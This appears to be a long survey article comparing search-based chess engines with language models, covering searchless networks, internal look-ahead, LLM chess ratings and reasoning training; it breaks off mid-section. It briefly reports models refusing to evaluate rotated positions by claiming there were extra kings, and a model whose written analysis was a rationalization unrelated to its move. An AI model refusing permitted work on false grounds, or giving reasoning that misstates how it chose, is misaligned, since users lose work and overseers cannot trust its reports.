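The table describes a language model after pretraining. Developers also train current models with reinforcement learning, which, unlike pretraining, rewards results. The row on looking ahead is the hardest to fill in for a language model, because it has no search tree but can still prepare for later tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a model that represents a goal in advance and uses it to shape the text leading up to it.

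| | Stockfish | AlphaZero-style system | Pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The current position | The current position, with some earlier ones | The text so far |
| Training target | Evaluations by a strong Leela network | The search's move preferences and the results of games | The next token |
| Source of data | Positions from engine games | Self-play | Text, mostly written by people |
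| Computation per decision | A small network, run on millions of positions per second | A large network, run on each new position in the tree (80,000 per second for AlphaZero in 2017) | A large network, run once per token |
| Where looking ahead happens | Alpha-beta search | MCTS | Inside the network's layers, or in the text it writes |
| What corrects errors in training | Evaluations by a stronger network | Search and the results of games | The tokens that actually came next |
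| What corrects errors in use | Deeper search | More simulations | Only text written afterward |

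## The same kind of network with different targets, and with search taken away

Game engines and language models differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't show which difference matters most. Researchers have learned more by changing one thing at a time, such as turning off an engine's search or training the same kind of network to predict something else.

### Learning to predict Stockfish

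Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play if it learned from an engine that searches but did no searching itself. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

They then trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The network receives a position and one legal move, and assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chances between 0% and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, uses the probabilities to calculate each move's average winning chance, and plays the move with the highest average. It never examines the opponent's replies. Stockfish has in effect done the search in advance, and the network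 is trained to reproduce the results.

The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data. The researchers also ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs:

| Program | Policy alone | Evaluation alone | With search |
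|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations when searching | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, 400 simulations when searching | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | | 2299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | | | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | | 2935 |

AlphaZero and Leela play the move with the highest probability when they use the policy alone. When they use only the evaluation, they evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best one.

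### What the rating gaps measure

AlphaZero and Leela each used the same network with and without search, so these gaps isolate the effect of search. Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 478 to its evaluation. For Leela, the gains were 566 and 440 points. A 566-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 96%. These gains came from 400 simulations, a very short search for either program. Playing by evaluation alone beats playing by policy alone, possibly because it already looks one turn ahead, which takes about 30 network runs per move.

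The 412-point gap between the largest network and its Stockfish teacher comes mostly from what the network failed to learn. The teacher plays the move with the highest evaluation, so a network that predicted those evaluations perfectly would play just as well without any search. Some of the gap may also arise because the network is given only the current position and can't detect an approaching draw by repetition. Doubling the network from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger networks would close the gap.

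Stockfish's two ratings come from about the same amount of thinking time, because a typical position has around 30 legal moves. As the teacher, Stockfish had to divide its time equally among them. It was 224 points stronger when it could concentrate on the promising moves.

The near-tie between Leela's policy and the largest network is much less informative because the two programs differ in size, training data, target and access to earlier positions. Any of these differences could have favored one over the other.

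In games against people and bots, the network also got a little help from search, because it tended to switch between winning plans without finishing the game. When it gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest.

People often describe networks like this as playing at grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the term because the evidence comes from fast online games and engine tournaments, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses it for a newer Leela network, and reports that the network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Many players weaker than a grandmaster would also be expected to do that.

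### One design trained on people and on search

Monroe and colleagues used the transformer design they developed for Leela to train two networks with different targets. Maia-3 learned from blitz games between people and predicts the move a player of a given rating would make. Leela-CF, Leela's newer transformer, predicts the moves that a search of about 600 positions would rank highest.

Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves in a test of 884,049 positions. The previous best was 55.9%, from a network more than four times as large that also used search. Leela-CF was rated 2374 when it played by policy alone and 2466 when it played by evaluation alone. In the same tournament, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was again rated 2299.

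This is nearly a controlled test of the training target, but Leela-CF has 191 million parameters and Maia-3 has 79 million, and the two never played in the same tournament. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) allows a rough comparison. In its games against a weakened Stockfish, Maia-3 had a rating of 2271 when told that both players were rated 2800, while Ruoss and colleagues' largest network had 2505. Combining the two sets of results puts Leela-CF's policy about 300 points ahead of Maia-3. This estimate is shaky because it joins two pools of opponents whose results conflict elsewhere. In Badanin's games, the network with 136 million parameters did better than the one with 270 million.

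The network's design seems to matter about as much for strength. Playing by policy alone, Leela's older convolutional network had a rating of 2096, 278 points below Leela-CF, which is almost the same size. In a stricter comparison of small networks with the same training, Monroe and colleagues changed only how attention accounts for the positions of squares on the board, and gained 83 points. The same change also improved the prediction of human moves, so a better design can help whether a network is trained to play well or to imitate people, including their mistakes.

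Miłosz and colleagues tested the effect of the training target more cleanly by keeping both the network's design and its starting parameters fixed. They trained a copy of a released Leela transformer further on puzzles alone. The copy's accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. The copy had probably learned to look for wins that weren't there, because every puzzle has a winning move and most positions in a game do not.

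The amount of information in a target matters too. Small networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained only on Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of puzzles, while those trained on evaluations of every legal move solved 83.3%. A position provides about 30 evaluations but only one best move, and most of the difference disappeared when both kinds of network had the same number of training examples.

### Looking ahead inside the network

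A network that plays well without a search tree might rely entirely on recognizing patterns in the current position, or it might work out some future moves within its layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves inside the policy network from Leela that Ruoss and colleagues had tested. (Ruoss and colleagues described it as convolutional, but it is a transformer that treats each square as a token.)

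The researchers kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, choosing those that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they changed Leela's preferred move by making a small change to the board, such as removing a piece. They ran the network on the changed board and copied its internal numbers for one square, at one layer, into a run on the original board. If Leela's preference shifted, the replaced numbers had contained information used in choosing the original move.

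The square where the player's second move would land, two turns into the future, mattered much more than squares with no obvious role in the solution. Replacing the numbers for the second move's square at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Even the most important of the squares with no obvious role had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

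Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information could affect the first move. One attention component often linked the landing square of the later move to that of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only the weight for this link to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could also read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

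This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. But the puzzles were chosen to make looking ahead likely, and the experiments followed only one line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions.

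The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits the depth of this internal calculation. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often a newer Leela network could complete a forced checkmate without search. It succeeded in 99.9% of positions with a mate in one, 92.6% with a mate in three and 58.0% with a mate in five. A search program can keep extending its tree until it reaches the mate.

### Finding the right move and playing another

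The network may compute the right move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) skipped the later layers of the same Leela network to read out the move it would choose after each of its 15 layers. Playing strength rose from about 350 at the input to 1082 after the eleventh layer and 2268 at the end, with most of the gain in the last few layers.

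But in thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first and the final layer did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these cases and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The network still represented the future moves, and they still affected its output. A probe could identify the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles the network solved.

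The moves the network abandoned were often sacrifices, and in 68% of cases it replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safety. They tested this by changing the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong by abandoning the right move. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change corrected 519 wrong answers and made 129 correct answers wrong.

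The training target did not cause the mistake, because the kind of search used to produce Leela's training data put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move when the researchers ran it on these positions. Such positions are probably rare in self-play, so the network learned a preference that usually works and applied it to positions where it fails. A longer search usually corrects the mistake, because the program plays out the sacrifice and evaluates the positions that follow.

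### Training the network to play without search

Leela's policy network learns to predict the moves a search will favor, which is not quite the same as learning to play well without search. Its training games are also played with search, so the network is trained on few of the positions that its own mistakes would lead to.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by having the network play itself without search. After each move, they computed

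advantage = (1 − opponent's expected score after the move) − player's expected score before it

using the network's own evaluation. If a player expected to score 0.60 and the opponent expected only 0.30 after the move, the advantage was 0.10, and training made that move more likely. To keep the network from settling on a few favorite moves, they added a penalty:

penalty = Σ original probability × log (original probability / new probability)

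The penalty becomes very large if the network assigns almost no probability to a move that the original gave a high probability. It has almost no effect on moves that the original rated as very unlikely.

After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8, and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. Since this was the best of many versions, luck may account for some of the gain. A version with slightly different settings raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 94.9%. In 71% of the original network's failures, the correct move had been its second choice, so training often had to raise it by only one place. These gains are small compared with the hundreds of points that 400 simulations added in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. A much longer training run might achieve more.

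### Positions unlike the training data

A network without search has to rely on what it learned from its training positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured how well that learning carries over to unfamiliar positions. They trained a transformer of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move and did not prevent it from choosing illegal moves. They also removed from the training data every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens.

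| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with shuffled pieces (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| White has up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network chose legal moves most of the time even on absurd boards, so it had clearly learned rules that apply beyond its training data. It had more trouble choosing good moves. Agreement with Stockfish is an imperfect measure of move quality, especially in opening positions with many reasonable moves, but on the boards full of knights, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time.

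Complete games are better evidence. At ordinary chess, the network finished third in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish. In Chess960, where the rules are almost the same but the pieces start on different squares, it finished fifth. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces.

On Lichess, however, the network's ratings were about the same for ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces weakens both the network and its human opponents. Stockfish, which searches in the same way from any starting position, is weakened much less.

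### Trading training for search

Training and search can partly replace each other, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much more of one makes up for less of the other. Jones used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect opposite sides. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved them at many stages of training, and tested some of the 9×9 networks with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

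With ten times as much computation in training, a program needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation in search to play equally well. For example, if one program searches 150 positions per move, a program with ten times the training could match it by searching about 10. This reduction can continue only until the program searches a single position per move, because there is then no search left to remove.

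Jones had expected computation during play to be far more effective than computation during training. A search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. On the other hand, the cost of training is paid once and the cost of search is paid at every move. If training costs T and all the searches the program will ever run cost S, the heavier training is cheaper overall when

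10T + S/15 < T + S

or when S is more than about 9.6 times T. A program that will play billions of games should therefore get more training, and one that will play a single important match should search more.

Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough for the best networks to play almost perfectly, so the exact rate may not hold for chess. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, another small board game. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) uses results from those two games to suggest that AlphaZero would have been stronger with a network up to 100 times larger and the same training time. This assumes that the pattern extends to chess and Go. A larger network would also have examined fewer positions per second.

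For chess, Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured what search adds to one small AlphaZero-style network. It has 6.3 million parameters, and training it took 2.5 days on eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of about $43. The ratings come from games against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on its search:

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
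| None (policy alone) | 1658 | |
| 100 | 2456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3251 | 137 |

The first 100 simulations added more than all later ones combined. Each further tenfold increase added less than the one before, although the last still gave a substantial gain.

Braun also tested whether extra search could make up for a smaller network. A student network with about a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters was 291 points weaker when both ran 64 simulations per move. It needed 850 simulations, about 13 times as many, to match the teacher. But the student could run only 186 simulations in the time its teacher took for 64, because managing the search tree takes time however small the network is. With 186 simulations, it was still 166 points weaker.

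In a separate test with a different student and teacher, the teacher's lead grew from 176 points when each side used 25 simulations to 258 points when each used 250. The teacher gained more from the extra search because its better network guided the search toward better moves.

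## How well general language models play chess

Networks trained only on chess can play very well without search. General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, learned chess from whatever game records, puzzles and discussions were in their training text. For years they played badly and often made illegal moves. In October 2026, the best one with a measured rating was much stronger than an average online player but weaker than a typical master.

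### Ratings from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Model | Rating | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | about 1700 | Games against chess engines |
| August 2025 | o3 | 1686 | Games between language models |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 1395 | Games between language models |
| December 2025 | o3, low reasoning effort | 758 | Games against a weakened engine, chess.com scale |
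| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | A public leaderboard |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 2071 | Games against eight engines, Lichess scale |
| October 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 2201 | Games against eight engines, Lichess scale |

The oldest model in the table, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, output its moves without writing any reasoning. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, cite the estimate of around 1700 and call it an anomaly, because language models generally struggled with chess.

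In August 2025, o3 won a knockout chess tournament between eight language models, held by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle. Each match had at most four games, too few to measure strength, so the organizers based their ranking on more than 40 matches between each pair of models. Chessdom gives the resulting ratings as an estimated 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok 4. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ranking by February 2026.

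*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) started with a much easier test, in which more than 50 models each played 30 games against a program that chose legal moves at random. Before moving, a model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Only o3 at medium reasoning effort won all 30 games. GPT-4o won one game, lost two and drew 27. Its games lasted 195 turns on average, close to the limit of 200, so it usually survived without managing to give checkmate.

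At low effort, o3 then earned its rating of 758 against a weakened chess engine, slightly above the chess.com average but more than 900 points below its Kaggle rating. Kolasani and colleagues gave the model no record of earlier moves, and it lost if it repeatedly failed to give a valid command or took too long to answer. They also used the engine's skill levels to tie their ratings to those of chess.com players, while Kaggle based its ratings on games between language models. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also has conflicting ratings, since the leaderboard Doroshenko (2026) quotes in *AI Benchmark Digest* put it at 1869.

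*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) gives the most informative ratings because it also includes human ratings on the same scale. Each model played four games against each of eight engine opponents rated from 1978 to 2865. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, and the median FIDE master, two titles lower, has 2470. By the Elo formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 4.5% against the median grandmaster. However, the grandmasters earned their ratings in fast games, while the models could write long reasoning before each move.

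Each model played only 32 games, so the margin of error is wide, roughly 175 rating points in either direction for Gemini. Gemini's rating corresponds to a score of about 10 out of 32 against these opponents, and GPT-5.6 Sol's to about 7.5, so the gap could easily be luck. More games would have been expensive, because a single game with Sol often cost over $15.

None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. The best current model may therefore play better than 2201.

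### Losing track of the board

A chess engine stores the position in memory and updates it exactly after every move, whereas a language model has to work out the position from text. Many tests use FEN, a standard notation that describes the board row by row, with a letter for each piece and a digit for each run of empty squares. For example, Black's back row after a knight has left it is "r1bqkbnr", and the model has to count along the row to find out what is on a given square.

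*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested chess understanding separately from playing strength. Its 3,500 questions fall into five categories: the rules and the state of the board, common tactical patterns, short tactics, judging which side is better, and choosing the right comment on a move. GPT-5 with reasoning did best of the 15 models tested, with 79.3% correct overall and 97% in the first category. Without reasoning, it scored 44.0% overall.

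Wen and colleagues then looked at the questions GPT-5 got wrong even with reasoning. The model sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or described a piece that didn't exist. Overall accuracy rose significantly when the researchers added a plain list of the pieces and their squares, although the FEN already contained that information. Some of the models' apparent weakness at chess was therefore trouble reading the notation.

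*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on chess positions altered in ways that don't change who is better. The hardest test rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees. Pawns move in only one direction, but the other pieces move the same way on a rotated board, so a model should give both versions the same evaluation. The most consistent of the six models gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

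The models also output a refusal instead of an evaluation for 1,367 of the rotated positions. In 818 of these refusals, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each color.

Other changes affected the evaluations less. When Hu and colleagues replaced the FEN with a description in words, GPT-5.1's two evaluations stayed within three pawns of each other for 97.4% of pairs, compared with 54.2% for the least consistent model. The rotated boards were also very unusual, with the white king on one of the two rows nearest Black's side in 444 of the 500. Five of the six models answered without reasoning. The test is therefore much better evidence of how unreliable quick answers are on strange boards than of how a reasoning model plays an ordinary game.

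### Making illegal moves

A model that loses track of the board may choose a move that is common in similar games but illegal in this one. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, White's bishop on b5 attacks Black's knight on c6, and a common reply is 3...Nd4, which moves the knight to d4. If Black plays 3...d6 instead, moving the knight to d4 on the next turn would usually be illegal, because it would expose Black's king to the bishop.

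If Black plays 3...d6 instead and White castles (4.O-O), 4...Nd4 is illegal. Moving the pawn from d7 to d6 emptied the only square between the knight and Black's king on e8, so moving the knight would expose the king to White's bishop. If Black plays 4...Bd7, the black bishop blocks the line and the knight can move again on the next turn.

To reject 4...Nd4, a model has to combine four facts: White's bishop is on b5, Black's knight is on c6, Black's king is still on e8, and d7 is empty. FEN records the last fact in the "2" of "ppp2ppp", which stands for the empty squares d7 and e7. A model that relies on how often Nd4 follows Bb5 will miss the pin.

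On ChessQA, GPT-5 sometimes reasoned incorrectly about which moves were legal, even after writing a long analysis. In one kind of error, it contradicted itself about which moves the rules forced.

### Calculating several moves ahead

Short tactics were the hardest category in ChessQA, with an average score of 17.4% across all runs. Judging a position was also difficult. GPT-5 with reasoning chose the right evaluation from five options only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

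Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated both the first move a model chose and the line of play it predicted would follow. They counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the expected score by at least ten percentage points. On 1,000 puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a first move that wasn't a mistake 82.5% of the time, but only 66.9% of its full lines were free of mistakes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 81.9% and 65.1%.

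In 1,000 positions from human games, 89.0% of Gemini's first moves were free of mistakes. If it kept up that rate, it would play 40 moves without a mistake in only about one game in 100. A strong engine exploits such mistakes, which helps explain why a model that usually chooses reasonable moves can still lose most games against engines.

Reasoning reduces these errors. In Kolasani and colleagues' games, OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% of its moves at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort. GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't write out reasoning before it answers, blundered on 31.3%. But written calculation depends on the model keeping track of each imagined position, and one misplaced piece can make the rest of the line wrong. GPT-5 also sometimes analyzed a puzzle correctly and then chose a different move, or concluded that no solution existed.

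### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested how much models rely on familiar positions. They used 500 positions from each of three groups:

- Familiar positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Positions reached by ten random moves per side and absent from that database.
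- Boards with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table gives the average loss per move in centipawns, judged by Stockfish. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

| Model | Familiar | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
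| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 did worse than random legal moves in both unfamiliar groups, partly because of the penalty for illegal moves. But even its legal moves on the random boards were no better than random ones.

The share of illegal moves rose just as steeply. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 8.2% after random moves and 51.6% on random boards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 2.2% to 17.0% and 72.0%, although nearly half of its failures were answers in invalid notation.

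Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that random boards may be harder to play well for reasons unrelated to memory. They consider the illegal moves better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who had fully learned the rules could still choose bad moves on a strange board but should rarely choose illegal ones.

Their conclusion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization is less convincing. They base it on the finding that every 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% in familiar positions but by only 3.8% on random boards. But GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens per random board, compared with 3,400 per familiar position, so even perfect play on the random boards would have reduced the loss by only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most on the random boards, where it reduced the average loss by about 550 centipawns.

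### What training on chess changes

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on chess puzzles. Each model wrote several answers to a position, and training made higher-scoring answers more likely. In one version, a move scored 1 if it was the puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. In the other, its score was the winning chance that Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network predicted.

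The second version generally worked better. A model that never finds the solution gets no useful feedback from scores of zero, but it can still learn from scores that show one wrong move is less bad than another. Every model still leveled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5% for models rated around 1800. Training two of the models first on 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning didn't help.

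Hwang and colleagues attribute this ceiling to a lack of chess knowledge from pretraining. They gave the original models a position and one to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. None of the models ever answered correctly. Reinforcement learning can make good answers more frequent, but a model that can't keep track of the position rarely produces good analysis to reinforce.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues therefore taught a model with 7 billion parameters more chess before reinforcement learning. One set of examples gave the best move in each position, and another gave the best line of four to six turns with an estimate of how much it would gain. After reinforcement learning, models trained on either set were about equally strong. A model trained on both kinds of example and some other chess data beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tests.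 It still did poorly in full games against o3, perhaps because its training covered openings poorly.

Examples that described an alpha-beta search in words were poor training material because most of the text was stock phrases that a model could quickly memorize, with relatively few moves and evaluations.

The training examples also affected whether the model's written reasoning matched its move. After training on best moves, the model often played a good move that had little to do with the analysis it had just written. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the move was effectively fixed before the model wrote the analysis, which was then a rationalization. The model's reasoning mostly agreed with its moves when it was trained on best lines instead. Another language model judged the agreement, so the exact rates are uncertain. In both cases, reinforcement learning reduced false statements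 about the board, although it rewarded only the final answers.

This is also a reason to be cautious about larger models' explanations. Kelly cites Gemini 3's comments on piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety as evidence of strategic reasoning. The comments show that the model can write about these concepts, but not that the concepts determined its move.

### A general limit or too little training?

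Pleiss and colleagues suggest that chess may reveal that language models have a general difficulty applying rules to new problems. Hwang and colleagues think the models have simply had too little training on chess.

Too little training is the better explanation for the low ratings. Hwang and colleagues mention a language model that reached a rating of 1788 without search after training on 20 billion tokens of complete games, and Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, which reads the board through a Leela network, reached 2697. Training also helps models choose legal moves. The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained chose legal moves 90% of the time on absurd boards with up to 15 white knights, while Gemini 3 Flash, with minimal reasoning, did so 48% of the time on the random boards. The two sets of boards differ, but the gap is large.

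More chess training doesn't remove the weakness in unfamiliar positions, though. On the boards full of knights, the same network rarely found Stockfish's move, and Balogh and Jelasity could still force illegal moves from their chess models. KataGo has similar trouble with surrounded rings, so the weakness is not specific to language models. Engines can correct many such errors by searching, and their code prevents illegal moves.

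The evidence is weaker that this applies to language models' reasoning in general. Pleiss and colleagues cite scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, as evidence of persistent limitations. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9%. Pleiss and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash only at their lowest reasoning settings. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss on random boards by 65%, so those two models might do much better on such boards at full effort.

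## How search and reinforcement learning have entered language models

A short search adds hundreds of rating points to a chess network, and developers have tried to get similar gains from language models. They have used models inside search programs, trained models to write out a search as text, trained them on the results of earlier searches, and rewarded them when an automatic checker accepted their answers.

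### A search program around the model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters to read and write board games as text. It has the same design as Google's Gemini models, but it was trained only on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. For chess, the team used 3.1 billion positions and 54.3 billion Stockfish evaluations of moves.

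AlphaZero's search needs a separate program that applies the rules. Here the language model does that job as well, and a simulation has four steps:

1. The program starts at the current position and follows the moves that AlphaZero's selection rule picks, until it reaches a move it hasn't tried.
2. It gives the model the last position and that move. In a single run, the model writes the new position, the legal moves there, and a winning chance for each.
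3. The program uses the highest of these chances as its evaluation of the new position. It builds a policy from the five best moves, then spreads 5% of the probability over all legal moves so that the search can still try the others.
4. It adds the evaluation to the averages along the path, as AlphaZero does.

When the simulations are finished, the program plays the most visited move.

| Simulations per move | Chess rating | Gain over the row above | Average time per move |
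|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | | |
| 100 | 2988 | 65 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 100 | 2 minutes |
| 500 | 3131 | 43 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 26 | 6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 52 | 12 minutes |

The rating gains are more informative than the absolute ratings. Schultz and colleagues tied their scale to engines' blitz ratings, but they warn that the versions with search are far too slow for blitz. Ruoss and colleagues' largest searchless network is rated 2926 on that scale, but 2299 in their own tournament.

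The first 100 simulations added only 65 points, compared with about 800 for Braun's small AlphaZero-style network. A likely reason is that the language model was trained on Stockfish evaluations that each took at least a second of search, so its evaluations already reflected much of what a short search would find. The method is also slow. Stockfish at full strength, with two seconds per move, rated 265 points higher than the version that took 12 minutes.

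The model followed the rules accurately enough for this kind of search. On randomly generated boards, it wrote the correct next position 99.6% of the time, so it would write ten correct positions in a row about 96% of the time. If its output is malformed, the program gives that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it from then on. But this check can't detect errors in a well-formed board, such as a bishop on the wrong square.

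### Search written out as text

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search without an outside program. They built minimax trees up to three turns deep using Stockfish's evaluations, wrote each tree out as text, and trained the model further on these texts. Each text gives a position, its best moves, the positions after those moves, and finally the chosen move. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider in each position and how many turns to look ahead.

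In one example, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. It then wrote out three candidate moves, evaluated the position after each, and switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The search trees it wrote had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better as the trees grew. The largest tree in the playing tests had four moves per position and went two turns deep, for at most 20 new positions, while Stockfish examines millions per second.

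Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, but without a prescribed tree format. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required layout, not on how the model reached it. During training, the model's answers grew much longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in them. In one answer, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches a fourth-degree polynomial, then writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

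On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This kind of reasoning therefore works very well, but it differs from a tree search in several ways:

| | Tree search in a chess engine | A reasoning model's text |
|---|---|---|
| What branches | The legal moves, which ordinary code lists | Whatever alternatives the model writes down |
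| What scores a branch | A numerical evaluation, or the result of a finished game | The model's own written judgment, if it writes one |
| What forces a return | The program, which starts again from the current position after each MCTS simulation | Nothing: the model goes back only if it generates text that does so |
| Where the state is | In memory, updated exactly | In the text, where it may be wrong |

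Nothing forces a language model to return to an earlier step, and this measurably lowers its accuracy. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, answered 79.8% of the 2024 AIME questions correctly on a single attempt. With 64 independent attempts per question, at least one was right for 90.0% of the questions, so on some questions the model could find the answer but often stayed on a wrong path. Choosing the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

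Extra attempts help much less if the model can't correct itself within each one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write long reasoning, a vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

Reasoning in free text also has an advantage over searching through legal moves, because the model can try a simpler version of the problem or check its result by a different method.

### Training on what a search found

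AlphaZero's network learns to predict which moves its search will select. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues applied the same idea to written chess analysis. Their model, QUEEN, connects a Leela network of 240 million parameters to SmolLM3, an open language model with about 3 billion. Extra attention layers between the two let the language model use Leela's internal numbers for all 64 squares each time it writes a token.

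The researchers first trained only these connecting layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces, using questions that a program could answer, such as which pieces are on the g-file or which would attack d5 after a given series of moves. They then taught the model the format of an analysis with about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After this step, the model's rating was 1782.

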